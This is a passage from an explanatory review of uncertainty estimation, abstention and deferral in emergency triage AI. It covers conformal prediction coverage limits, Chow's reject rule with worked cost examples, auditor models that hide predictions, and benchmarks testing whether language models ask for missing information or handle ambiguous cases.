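The 90% is an average over all patients. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population split into groups of 90% and 10%, where the sets are always right for the larger group and always wrong for the smaller, yet overall coverage is still 90%. In Sax and colleagues' study, about 3% of visits involved a critical need, so a model could leave the true answer out for every one of those patients and still have 97% coverage.

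One remedy is to calibrate each outcome separately. The software then decides whether to keep "emergency" by comparing the new patient only with past patients who really were emergencies. Vazquez and Facelli call this the Mondrian method and recommend it when some outcomes are rare. For 90% coverage, however, it needs at least nine past emergencies. With eight, the cutoff would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the software keeps "emergency" for everyone. If 3% of visits are emergencies, a hospital would need about 300 visits to collect nine.

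A minimum of nine is still far too few for reliable results. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) repeatedly calibrated a model of tissue images to a target of 90% coverage. With 10 images per calibration, 19% of the calibrations gave less than 85% coverage. With 200, none did. The worked example with 19 patients is no better than the 10-image case. According to a formula in Angelopoulos and Bates, it has about a 20% chance of giving less than 85% coverage and an 8% chance of giving less than 80%. The guarantee is an average over all the sets of 19 patients the hospital might have drawn, but the hospital draws one set and may use it for months.

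Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 calibration patients, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%. If emergencies make up 3% of visits, collecting 1,000 of them would take roughly 33,000 visits.

Even a large calibration set gives no guarantee for an individual. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that such a guarantee is impossible without assumptions about how the data arise. Kompa and colleagues compare a guarantee that holds only on average to giving a cancer patient the average five-year survival for the disease instead of a figure based on the patient's own characteristics. It would therefore be wrong to tell the nurse that this woman's set has a 90% chance of being right.

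The coverage guarantee can also fail when the mix of patients changes. If a hospital calibrates on equal numbers of infants and adults and then treats 95% adults, the 90% guarantee no longer applies. Smaller changes, such as a flu season or a new clinic that takes the minor cases, could have the same effect. Developers can give more weight to calibration patients who resemble the new ones, but this works only if they know how the mix has changed and the relationship between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same. They can also favour recent patients, but that leaves fewer cases to calibrate on.

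The method can also help detect unfamiliar patients. The developer scores ordinary patients by their distance from the training data and flags a new patient who is further away than the cut-off. COMPOSER, the sepsis model covered later, uses a conformal test for unfamiliar patients. Such a test limits how many ordinary patients it flags by mistake, but it does not guarantee that it will catch the unfamiliar ones.

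Finally, coverage doesn't measure what staff do with the set. Suppose a patient belongs in level 2 and the set is "level 2 or 3". If the nurse chooses level 3, she under-triages the patient, but the set still counts as correct. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) addresses this by adding a penalty for harmful actions when the software chooses a set. On chest X-rays, the share of patients with a serious condition for whom the system recommended no action fell from 4.68% to 0.54%. However, the average loss from its decisions, on a scale set in advance, rose from 0.391 to 1.181 because it recommended more unnecessary action.

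Li and Yu also show that when cases are rare, an absence of errors is weak evidence of a low error rate. Their system made no harmful errors on 42 images of one skin cancer, but they still could not certify an error rate below 5%. Certifying that at 95% confidence would take 59 cases with no errors, even without their allowance for testing many options at once.

### Chow's rule and the cost of a mistake

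In papers published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should reject a case, originally for character recognition. Under his rule, the classifier chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. Hu gives a version for problems where some errors are worse than others, as in triage.

Suppose a missed emergency costs 20, a needlessly urgent level costs 1, a review costs 0.5 and a correct decision costs nothing. The units are arbitrary. If the patient's risk of being an emergency is p, the expected costs are:

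- Routine level: 20p
- Urgent level: 1 − p
- Review: 0.5

Review has a lower expected loss than the routine level when 20p is more than 0.5, so when the risk p is above 2.5%. It has a lower expected loss than the urgent level when 1 − p is more than 0.5, so when p is below 50%. The software should therefore request a review when the risk is between 2.5% and 50%.

Chow's original version treats all errors as equally serious. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a review, the software abstains when the probability is between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example c = 0.2, which gives a band from 20% to 80%. Both limits are wrong for triage, even though the band matches the usual idea of low confidence.

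| Risk | Cost of routine level | Cost of urgent level | Cost of review | Cheapest choice | Choice with a 20–80% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.50 | Routine | Routine |
| 10% | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Review | Routine |
| 30% | 6.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Review | Review |
| 70% | 14.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Urgent | Review |

At a risk of 10%, the symmetric band treats the model as confident and assigns a routine level, which would miss 100 emergencies among 1,000 such patients. At 70%, it sends a patient for review who should get an urgent level. The choice between routine and urgent is hardest at 4.8%, where 20p equals 1 − p, rather than at 50%, where the outcome is hardest to predict.

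At that point either level has an expected loss of about 0.95, so a review with a higher loss is never worthwhile. In a crowded department, staff could be so busy that a review has a loss of 0.9, which would shrink the band to between 4.5% and 10%.

The costs are value judgements, and a hospital may prefer to set a limit on the number of alerts instead of assigning costs. Kompa and colleagues explain that one kind of rule can be converted into the other. For example, if the limit forces the hospital to raise the bottom of the band from 2.5% to 4%, the hospital is acting as if a review cost 0.8.

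Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. But an inexact probability still leads to the right decision if it falls on the correct side of each limit, so it makes no difference whether a risk is 70% or 90%. Near the 2.5% limit, even a small error can change the decision. If the model gives a risk of 2% to elderly patients whose true risk is 4%, they get a routine level at an expected cost of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a review.

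### When the reviewer is wrong

So far the calculation has assumed that every review finds the right answer. Suppose instead that the reviewer misses a share m of the emergencies among the flagged patients and gives a needlessly urgent level to a share f of the others. The expected cost of a review becomes

0.5 + 20mp + f(1 − p)

If the reviewer misses 10% of emergencies and over-triages 20% of other cases, the range of emergency probabilities that justifies review narrows from 2.5–50% to about 3.8–10.7%. Flagging a case outside the narrower range makes the expected result worse.

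Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 30% risk of an emergency. Without a flag, the software gives all of them an urgent level, which catches all 300 emergencies and over-triages 700 patients, for a penalty of 700. With a flag, the reviewer misses 30 emergencies (a penalty of 600) and over-triages 140 patients (a penalty of 140), and the reviews add 500, for a total of 1,240. The flag does harm even though the software's uncertainty about these patients was justified. Even a reviewer who never over-triaged anyone would have to miss fewer than 1 in 30 emergencies for the flag to be worthwhile.

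If the reviewer misses 30% of emergencies and over-triages 20% of the other patients, review is not the best choice at any level of risk. A 30% miss rate is plausible, since nurses in Sax and colleagues' study placed about 34% of the patients who needed a critical intervention outside the top two triage levels. A reviewer who has been warned and has more time may do much better. But flagged patients may be harder than average, so the reviewer's error rate has to be measured on flagged patients, as it is in some of the experiments covered later.

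The comparison also assumes that the software's level would take effect without a flag. In a department where the nurse always makes the final decision, the flag helps only as much as it improves her decision.

A review can be a further test instead of a second opinion. De Jong and colleagues describe a proposal to order a heart scan only when a model is uncertain about a patient's heart tracing. The same formula applies, with the scan's error rates replacing the reviewer's. For the invented patient, repeating the pulse and saturation readings would probably cost less than a senior doctor's time and remove more of the uncertainty.

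### Learning when to defer

The reviewer's error rate may also vary with the kind of patient, so using a single rate for everyone can flag the wrong cases. Learned deferral uses past cases to estimate where clinicians do better than the model. An influential early example is CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) presented in *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians*. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and trains a separate deferral model on the diagnostic model's predictions for a set of images, clinicians' diagnoses of the same images, and the correct answers. If clinicians were usually right and the diagnostic model was often wrong within a certain range of the model's scores, the system learns to defer cases in that range to a clinician.

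UK breast screening normally uses two readers and, if needed, an arbitrator. The combined system produced 25% fewer false positives than this process while finding as many cancers, and clinicians had to read 66% fewer images. Compared with single readers in a large US dataset, it produced 32% fewer false positives and reduced clinicians' workload by 55%. Dvijotham and colleagues also report that 40 cases from a new population were enough to adapt the system to it.

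These results do not carry over directly to triage. The method uses diagnoses that clinicians have already made, so it assumes they would reach the same conclusions after the software deferred a case to them. Qiang and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's decisions may depend on how the system communicates a deferral. In screening, the reader and the model also work from the same image, whereas a triage nurse can examine the patient and collect information the model lacks. To train such a system for triage, a hospital would need the triage levels that nurses chose without seeing a recommendation, along with an agreed correct level for each patient.

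## Tests of withheld predictions on stored emergency records

Most tests of abstention use the records of past patients whose outcomes are already known. Researchers run the model on these records, withhold its least certain predictions and score the rest. This puts no patient at risk and can cover hundreds of thousands of visits. However, the score covers only the patients whose predictions were kept, so it can rise even if the others do worse. Researchers also tested COMPOSER, the sepsis model, on stored records.

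### A disposition model that can answer "don't know"

Abdulai, Storm and Ehrlich (2025), in *I don't know*, used conformal prediction to predict disposition, meaning where a patient goes after the emergency department, usually a ward or home. They used 560,486 adult visits to one academic and two community hospitals between 2014 and 2017, and tested the model on a random sample of 56,000. Its area under the curve was 0.93. A confidence threshold determined how often the model returned "don't know" instead of a prediction. The patient numbers in the table are calculated from the percentages they report.

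| Setting | "Don't know" | Patients handed back | Patients kept | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 0% | 0 | 56,000 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 60% confidence | 4.9% | 2,744 | 53,256 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 90% confidence | 34.5% | 19,320 | 36,680 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The sensitivities of 0.72 and 0.88 describe different groups of patients, so the increase doesn't by itself show an improvement. The 0.88 excludes every admitted patient among the 19,320 for whom the model gave no answer.

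Suppose the hospitals admitted 30% of all patients and half of those handed back to staff. Then 16,800 patients were admitted, and without abstention the model identifies 12,096 of them. At the 90% setting, 9,660 of the 16,800 go back to staff. The model identifies 88% of the remaining 7,140, or 6,283, which is 37% of all admitted patients. To reach the original 12,096, staff would have to identify 5,813 of the 9,660, or about 60%. If they identify fewer, the department recognises fewer admissions than if it had followed the model for everyone. This break-even point falls to 53% if the hospitals admitted 40% of the patients handed back, and rises to 65% if they admitted 60%.

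Nurses may or may not reach that level. epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, summarises a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues in which nurses predicted admission during triage with a sensitivity of 64.8% and a specificity of 85.7%. The sensitivity is slightly above the 60% needed here, but it is an average that includes easy patients, and it comes from different hospitals. The model in that study had a sensitivity of 70.8%, and adding the nurses' predictions to the model did not improve it.

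There is some evidence that patients who are hard for a model to triage are also hard for clinicians. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Stroke Emergency Triage with Adaptive Uncertainty Estimation*, built a stroke model that learns from cases in which the clinician's triage decision disagreed with the MRI scan. The model's uncertainty scores aligned closely with those disagreements. This is a good reason to send patients with high uncertainty scores for a scan or to a specialist, as Yang and colleagues intend, rather than back to the same clinician with no new information.

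Quality Insights (2025), which employs Abdulai and Storm, announced that their study provides evidence of "more informed clinical decisions". The records can't support this claim, because the staff who treated the patients never saw the model's predictions. The records do support the organisation's other claim, of fewer misclassifications, among patients for whom the model did not withhold a prediction.

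### Errors among patients the model treats as certain

A hospital that relies on abstention will probably check patients less carefully when the model does give a prediction, so the errors in that group matter most. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, measured these errors directly. The CURA method trains a model to predict risk from clinical notes, with one penalty for confident mistakes and another that pulls each patient's predicted risk towards the rate of bad outcomes among the 100 or 200 patients with the most similar notes.

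Wang and colleagues tested CURA on five outcomes in MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. For death within seven days of discharge, they assumed that the model handled the patients with the least uncertain predictions and clinicians saw the rest. At most workload levels, the model missed fewer deaths with CURA than with the other training methods. They also calculated a false reassurance rate, the share of patients with the outcome whose predicted risk and uncertainty were both low. CURA had the lowest rate for four of the five outcomes.

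However, the uncertainty in this study is calculated from the predicted risk itself. For a risk p, it is

u = −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

The uncertainty score u is 0 when the predicted risk p is 0 or 100%, and 1 when p is 50%. Wang and colleagues counted a patient as falsely reassured if u and p were both below 0.1. Among low-risk patients, the "certain" ones (u below 0.1) are simply those with a predicted risk below about 1.3%. When p is below 50%, u rises with p, so an alert based on u would mostly duplicate a risk alert.

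The measure is also awkward for rare outcomes such as death within seven days, which occurred in only 0.88% of patients. A model that gave every patient a risk of 0.88% would be calibrated on average, but the measure would count all its predictions as certain, and they would be falsely reassuring for every patient who died.

CURA improved calibration, but it was still not good. For seven-day deaths, CURA reduced the Brier score from 0.032 to 0.015. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the patient died, 0 if not), so lower is better. Giving every patient the average risk of 0.88% would score about 0.009, assuming the test patients died at the same rate as the whole group. CURA ranks patients far better than a constant prediction would, with an area under the curve of 0.89, but its percentages should not be read as accurate risks.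 The notes were also discharge summaries, which clinicians write at the end of a hospital stay, when they have much more information than a triage nurse does.

Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* that most of the errors involved one group of patients. They asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, whether patients with acute kidney failure would die in hospital. All the patients had been admitted to intensive care through the emergency department, and the model received the notes from their first 24 hours in intensive care. It answered yes or no 30 times for each patient, and the researchers used the probabilities behind those answers in a conformal procedure with a target of 90% coverage. Half of the patients in the sample died.

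Coverage was 90.4% overall, but 99.7% for patients who died and 81.1% for survivors. In 67.1% of cases, the prediction set contained both outcomes, which amounts to "don't know". When the model gave a single answer, it was correct about 71% of the time, compared with 53% when it had to answer for every patient.

It did not help the survivors. The model gave a single answer for only 20.1% of them. No set was empty, so the model must have answered only "death" for the 18.9% of survivors whose sets left out the true outcome. It answered only "survival" for another 1.2%. Its single answers for survivors were therefore wrong about 94% of the time.

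The sample's equal mix of outcomes also makes the results look better. Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues drew the sample from records in which 19.3% of patients died. If the model made errors at the same rates in that population, about 63% of its single "death" answers would be wrong, and overall coverage would drop to about 85%. Such a model might still be useful as an early warning, because it almost never ruled out death in a patient who died, but it would be a poor basis for telling staff which predictions they can trust.

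GPT-4o missed a few deaths in the initial test, before the conformal step. The notes for those patients averaged 461 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 1,376 for the deaths it predicted correctly. Triage notes are usually much shorter than a day of intensive care notes, so these errors could be more common at triage.

### When the remaining predictions get worse

In the tests described so far, the score for the remaining patients has at least improved. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, found that it can also fall. They trained models to recognise 25 conditions in intensive care patients from the MIMIC databases, using measurements from the record, chest X-rays or both. The best of the standard models, MedFuse, used both and had an area under the curve of 0.739 when no predictions were withheld. The researchers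 then withheld more and more of its uncertain predictions, recalculated the score at each step and summarised the results in a single figure, 0.705. The summary figure was also lower than the original score for the other four standard models, at 0.625 compared with 0.681 for the one that used only measurements from the record.

Part of the fall comes from extreme settings that no hospital would choose, where the model withholds so many predictions that the mix of patients with and without the condition becomes very lopsided. But for many conditions, the scores also stayed flat or fell at moderate settings.

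Lechuga López and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration among patients who have the rarer conditions. For "other upper respiratory disease", MedFuse's average calibration error was 0.7 percentage points over all patients but 92 points among those with the disease, because the model was confident that they did not have it. Across the 25 conditions, performance with abstention was worse when the calibration error among patients with the condition was larger. The two other models that combined records with X-rays showed the same pattern.

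A model that is well calibrated overall can still make this kind of error among the patients with a condition. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a condition. A perfectly calibrated model gives 100 patients a risk of 50%, and 50 of them have it. It gives the other 900 a risk of 5.6%, and 50 of those have it too. If the model abstains for the 100 patients at 50%, it predicts "no" for everyone else and is right about 850 of 900. Accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, but the model misses all 50 remaining cases. Its area under the curve falls from 0.72 to 0.50, no better than chance, because abstention removed all the patients to whom the model had given a higher risk.

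Abstention can therefore appear to help on one measure but not on another. This example would look like a success if only accuracy were reported. Abdulai and colleagues' model is probably less prone to this problem, because it ranks patients much better and hospital admission is more common than most of the 25 conditions.

Correcting the probabilities did not reliably solve the problem. Temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor, left MedFuse's score with abstention at 0.705. Giving rare conditions more weight during training raised it to 0.764, slightly above the 0.742 that the reweighted model scored without abstention. However, the overall calibration error rose from 2.1 to 4.9 points. The gains also varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant. The study used intensive care records from one hospital, so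 the size of the effect at triage is unknown.

### Hiding predictions from a simulated clinician

None of these tests includes a clinician's decision, but *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) simulates one. Its records come from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and from MIMIC-IV-ED, which covers the emergency department of the Boston hospital. For the triage task, a model predicted whether a patient would die during the visit or enter intensive care within 24 hours (60,361 patients at Vanderbilt and 393,576 in Boston). For the discharge task, another model predicted whether the patient would return to the emergency department within 30 days (58,817 and 363,145).

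A second model, the auditor, chose which predictions to hide. Brown and colleagues tried three versions. Two predicted whether the first model was wrong, and one of these took the first model's uncertainty as an input. The third predicted whether that uncertainty would be in the upper half of its range across patients. The clinician got no notice that a prediction was hidden.

The clinicians' original decisions came from the records, but their responses to the model were simulated. A simulated clinician accepted a prediction only if it made the patient seem sicker. The clinician always accepted such a prediction if the patient was elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and had a 20% chance of accepting it for anyone else. The invented 74-year-old would therefore move from level 3 to level 2 whenever the model flagged her as high-risk,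 unless the auditor hid the prediction.

The table gives the area under the curve for each arrangement. The last column shows the range across the three auditors.

| Task and hospital | Model alone | Clinician alone | All predictions shown | Some predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
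| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

Hiding predictions mainly moved the results back towards what clinicians would have achieved without the software. This removed most of the model's benefit at triage, where it outperformed the clinicians, and prevented most of its harm at discharge, where the clinicians were better. At least one version did better than the clinician alone at Vanderbilt, but all three did worse in Boston. The discharge results call for some caution because about half of the patients in both datasets count as having returned within 30 days, which is surprisingly high.

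Brown and colleagues repeated the tests with an artificial model that gave the correct answer 95% of the time. In Vanderbilt triage, showing all its predictions produced an area under the curve of 0.941, and hiding some lowered it to between 0.772 and 0.842. The model's errors were random, so no auditor could have learned to find them, and most of the hidden predictions must have been correct.

Suppression could also be unfair if the auditor hid useful predictions more often in one group of patients than in another. To check this, Brown and colleagues compared patients by race, age and gender. Their measure is half the difference in sensitivity between two groups plus half the difference in false positive rate. If sensitivity is 80% in one group and 70% in the other, and the false positive rates are 20% and 16%, the measure is 5 + 2 = 7 percentage points.

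At least one form of suppression improved on the clinicians' performance without widening these gaps where the model outperformed the clinicians. When the clinicians outperformed the model, they were fairer than at least one form of suppression or not significantly different. With the realistic model, hiding some predictions was often fairer than showing them all. The uncertainty-based auditor was the fairest of the three in four of eight experiments, though the difference was statistically significant in only two. The age comparison is hard to interpret because the simulation assumes that clinicians always accept predictions for elderly patients.

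The rule that clinicians can only move patients to a more urgent level has a larger effect on the results. If the model wrongly gives a sick patient a low risk, the simulated clinician ignores it, so hiding that prediction changes nothing. The simulation therefore leaves out false reassurance, one of the main harms an uncertainty alert is meant to prevent. It can only show whether hiding predictions prevents unnecessary upgrades or blocks necessary ones. Brown and colleagues varied the 20% acceptance rate and got largely consistent results, but they did not test what happens without this rule.

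The simulated clinician also does nothing when a prediction is missing, whereas a real nurse might repeat the measurements or take the blank screen as reassurance. Brown and colleagues warn that staff may come to ignore predictions that appear only some of the time. Staff may also learn to trust any prediction that does appear, which would be dangerous if the auditor became less accurate as the patients changed. Brown and colleagues propose testing this in a trial with three groups, in which clinicians see a recommendation for every patient, for only some patients, or for none.

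## Tests of language models on ambiguous and incomplete cases

A triage conversation begins with much less information than a stored record contains, often a single sentence, and the right response may be to ask a question. If a patient typed only "I feel weak" into a chatbot, nobody could choose an acuity level from that. A language model can still write a fluent, specific answer, and the screen has no empty fields to show what information is missing.

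*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tests whether models ask for more information when they need it. Each of its 500 cases reveals a patient's information in one to three stages. At each stage, one of four actions is correct: ask for more information, advise self-care or monitoring, recommend non-urgent care, or recommend urgent care. Eleven models replied in free text to the patient's words, and a further model, GPT-5.5, sorted each reply into one of the four actions. When the correct action was to ask for more information, only 19.0% of replies did so. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend non-urgent care straight away.

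These figures make the models look slightly worse than they were, because the sorting model has to give each reply a single label. When a message said only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", ChatGPT-5.5 replied with self-care advice, then a long list of emergency signs, and finally some sensible questions. Some models labeled as not asking may have asked too late in the reply to be counted.

### One question or two

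*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns probabilities for options set by a developer instead of writing text. The test used 135 decision points from 62 of the public CARE-Bench cases. Clarification was the correct action at 37 of these points. Jev chose "clarify", one of four options, at 3 of the 37. Four general-purpose models, which also had to give probabilities for the same options, chose it at between 0 and 10.

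You and colleagues then asked Jev separately whether the information was sufficient to choose a care action now, without asking for anything first. They used two of Jev's interfaces: Choice, which gives a probability for each named option (here "true" and "false"), and Noul, which gives one probability that a statement is true. Both flagged 36 of the 37 points where the information was insufficient, but they also raised false alarms at 54 (Choice) and 53 (Noul) of the 98 points where it was sufficient.

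The positive predictive value is 36/(36 + 54) = 40% for Choice and 36/(36 + 53) = 40% for Noul. Flagging every decision point would have given 27%, so the alerts carry some information, but not much.

| Question put to Jev | Rule for flagging | Found, of 37 | False alarms, of 98 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four actions | "Clarify" is the most probable | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Four actions | Lower threshold for "clarify" | 17 | 16 | 52% |
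| Sufficiency, Choice | 50% or more | 36 | 54 | 40% |
| Sufficiency, Noul | 50% or more | 36 | 53 | 40% |
| Sufficiency, Noul | Higher threshold | 26 | 15 | 63% |

The wording mattered so much because, with four options, the model chooses "clarify" only if it rates that option above every care action. If a message suggests a routine appointment, the model may choose that instead, even when it also gives some weight to asking. With the separate question, the model only has to judge whether anything necessary is missing, and short patient messages usually omit something necessary.

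Much of the change in the table seems to come from the different threshold. A lower threshold found 17 of the 37 points, so Jev's four-option probabilities already contained some of the information. You and colleagues had used other cases to choose that threshold, and the higher one for Noul, to keep false alarms below 10%, but on the test cases false alarms came to about 16% and 15%. At these similar rates, the separate question found nine more of the 37, so it probably also helped Jev distinguish the cases, though nine cases is a small difference.

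Small changes in phrasing also affected the results. When You and colleagues reworded the first sentence of the sufficiency question without changing its meaning, Noul found 34 points and raised 40 false alarms, and 15 of its 135 decisions changed. Repeating the identical request changed only one decision. A hospital adopting such an alert would need to test the exact wording it planned to use.

A 40% positive predictive value is twice what clinicians wanted from the wrong-blood detector described earlier. The problem is that the alert would appear at two-thirds of all decision points. If only 10% of cases needed clarification, about one alert in six would be right. The absence of an alert is more informative, because only one of the 45 points that Choice classified as sufficient needed clarification. If this result held up in real patients, the question might therefore identify the third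 of cases in which it is safe to go ahead.

Jev's probabilities were less useful than its yes-or-no answers. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.215 for Noul and 0.276 for Choice. Giving every case the same 27% chance of needing clarification would have scored better, at 0.199.

The answers treated as correct in CARE-Bench are also open to doubt. GPT-5.5 helped rewrite the cases from older medical dialogues and draft the labels. A doctoral student in public health screened the flagged cases, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement. An experienced triage nurse might think some of the "false alarms" were reasonable questions. You et al. had also seen the test labels before they planned the comparison of the two interfaces.

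Jev did better when an option included what to do about the missing information. This test used 453 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with doctors' grading criteria. One option stated that the need for emergency care depended on missing risk factors, and that the next step was to seek them, with conditional advice where appropriate. Jev chose this option in 154 of the 180 conversations that doctors had judged to be conditional emergencies, but also in 61 of the 134 that were not emergencies. An alert based on this option might read "Urgent if she has chest pain. Ask about it." This is more useful to a nurse than a notice that information is insufficient, but it would still appear too often.

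### More conversation, but no better answers

In CARE-Bench, models given the short instruction averaged 58.4% accuracy over all stages of the public test cases and 73.9% at the final stage, when the patient had said the most. Part of the increase arises because the final stage seldom calls for clarification, which is the decision models get wrong most often.

Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*. They used software to turn 425 emergency records with known Emergency Severity Index levels into conversations between a nurse and a patient. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, assigned a level after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming), and again at four later points.

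The measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed squared disagreement / squared disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Because the difference between levels is squared, confusing level 1 with level 3 counts four times as much as confusing it with level 2.

| What the reader had | Six models | Three clinicians |
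|---|---|---|
| The complete record | 0.59–0.70 | Not tested |
| The first four turns | 0.32–0.47 | Not tested |
| The whole conversation | 0.33–0.46 | Not tested |
| As much as the reader wanted (50 conversations) | 0.01–0.30 | 0.89–0.94 |

In the last row's study, models and clinicians could commit to a triage level at each point in a conversation or wait for more information. Across all the simulated conversations, the models had committed by the halfway point in 68% to 89% of cases, while the clinicians tended to wait longer. The clinicians' agreement with the reference level ranged from 0.887 to 0.943 (the abstract gives 0.929 as the upper figure), and the best model's was 0.295.

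The clinicians' high scores still allow for many one-level errors. If patients are spread evenly over five levels, the squared disagreement expected by chance is 4, so a reader who was wrong by one level for 45% of patients would still score 0.89. The clinicians had worked in an emergency department for only three months to two years. Their high scores despite this limited experience make the models' results look worse, and show that the conversations contained enough information for a fairly junior reader to get close to the right level.

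The middle rows of the table show that the models did no better after the whole conversation than after four turns, and two of them did significantly worse. Making the models wait until the end would therefore delay their answers without improving them.

Srirag and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, meaning that the first information fixes the answer. When they deleted the chief complaint, agreement at the first point fell by 0.03 to 0.21, while deleting later parts of the conversation made almost no difference. By the end of the conversation, however, this drop had shrunk to between 0.01 and 0.09 and was statistically clear for only three of the six models. Models could often work out the complaint from the later turns. The evidence that models make little use of what follows the complaint is stronger than the evidence that anchoring is the reason.

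Claude and GPT-5.5 picked out more warning signs in the later turns of the most urgent cases than in the later turns of the least urgent ones. But in the four models whose probabilities were available, the typical probability given to the correct triage level fell from the first point to the last, by a factor of about two in one model and six in another. In 50 further conversations written by emergency clinicians, it fell in three of the four models. So for the invented patient, a model might correctly list her slow pulse and missing temperature and still become less likely to choose the right level.

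Comparing several models would not reveal the problem either, because the six models agreed with one another at about 0.7, far more than any of them agreed with the reference level in these conversations. All six tended to assign levels 2 and 3.

### When doctors disagree about the answer

Every test so far has assumed one correct action. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 914 cases from five public datasets and checked how far doctors agreed about them. The four possible answers were to monitor at home (A), see a doctor within weeks (B), see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C) or go to the emergency department now (D). The existing labels for 247 cases fitted this scale. Five emergency physicians from a group of 20 independently rated each of the other 667 cases, and could choose two neighbouring levels if both were reasonable.

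To separate clear cases from ambiguous ones, Linzmayer and colleagues averaged the squared gaps between each pair of ratings. They classed a case as ambiguous if this average was above 0.75. If three doctors choose C and two choose D, six of the ten pairs differ by one level, so the average is 0.6 and the case counts as consensus. If four choose D and one chooses B, four pairs differ by two levels, so the average is 1.6 and the case is ambiguous. By this rule, 217 cases were ambiguous, and agreement on them was barely better than chance.

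Unlike "I feel weak", these cases contain enough information to judge, but competent people judge them differently. Before the doctors rated anything, the team removed 68 cases with too little information for a defensible judgement, such as one whose only detail was that an infant had been crying for two hours. The benchmark therefore tests what models do when competent people disagree, but provides little evidence about whether they recognise an incomplete case.

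Of the 697 consensus cases, 527 had a single correct urgency level. Twelve models chose it between 53% and 85% of the time when they had to pick from lettered options. When they wrote an ordinary reply instead, and another model judged how urgent it sounded, under-triage increased for all twelve. Under-triage by Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate model on the lettered options, rose from 7.1% to 25.6%. In emergencies, the models commonly suggested calling a doctor first and mentioned the emergency department further down. The judging model agreed with two human readers on 75% and 84% of replies, while the two readers agreed with each other on 73%.

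Scoring the 217 ambiguous cases is harder. If only the majority vote counts as correct, a model is penalised for an answer that two of five specialists gave. Accepting any urgency level that one of them chose is too generous, because a model could always pick the least urgent of those levels and never be marked wrong.

Linzmayer and colleagues instead asked each model five times and compared the spread of its answers with the spread of the doctors' votes. One of their measures is the average number of levels by which the answers would have to move to match the votes. Suppose one doctor chooses B, two choose C and two choose D. A model that answers C every time scores 0.6, because a fifth of its answers would have to move down one level and two-fifths up one. A model that answers C three times and D twice scores 0.2. The models scored between 0.82 and 0.96, nearly a whole level. Their answers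 were generally more concentrated than the doctors', so repeated answers from a model would make these cases look more settled than they are. But five votes are a small sample, and a second panel would not have matched the first exactly.

This score shows whether a model's uncertainty resembles the doctors', but it is a poor guide to what the model should recommend, because a model could match the votes perfectly by giving similar patients different levels at random. A triage system needs a second score for the recommendation itself, which counts the harm if the more urgent view turns out to be right, as in the calculation based on Chow's rule. If the software displays "C or D", the display should count as correct only when doctors are divided between those levels.

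A model may be better at explaining a disagreement than at resolving it. GPT-5.4 saw the doctors' ratings for each ambiguous case, explained why they disagreed and chose a triage level. A physician who reviewed 20 of the most divided cases rated the explanations 4.75 out of 5 on average, but agreed with the model's level in only 10 cases and with the panel's middle rating in only 6. For cases like these, an alert that names the disputed point would probably help staff more than one that suggests a level.

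### ChatGPT Health and the forced answer

The best-known test of a consumer product, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), used a prompt that required one of the four levels, A to D, and did not allow "don't know" as an answer. The team, mostly at Mount Sinai in New York, tested OpenAI's health service between 9 and 11 January 2026, starting two days after its launch. The service was then running on gpt-5-mini in "thinking" mode. The team wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 versions in 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race or a relative's opinion, producing 960 responses.

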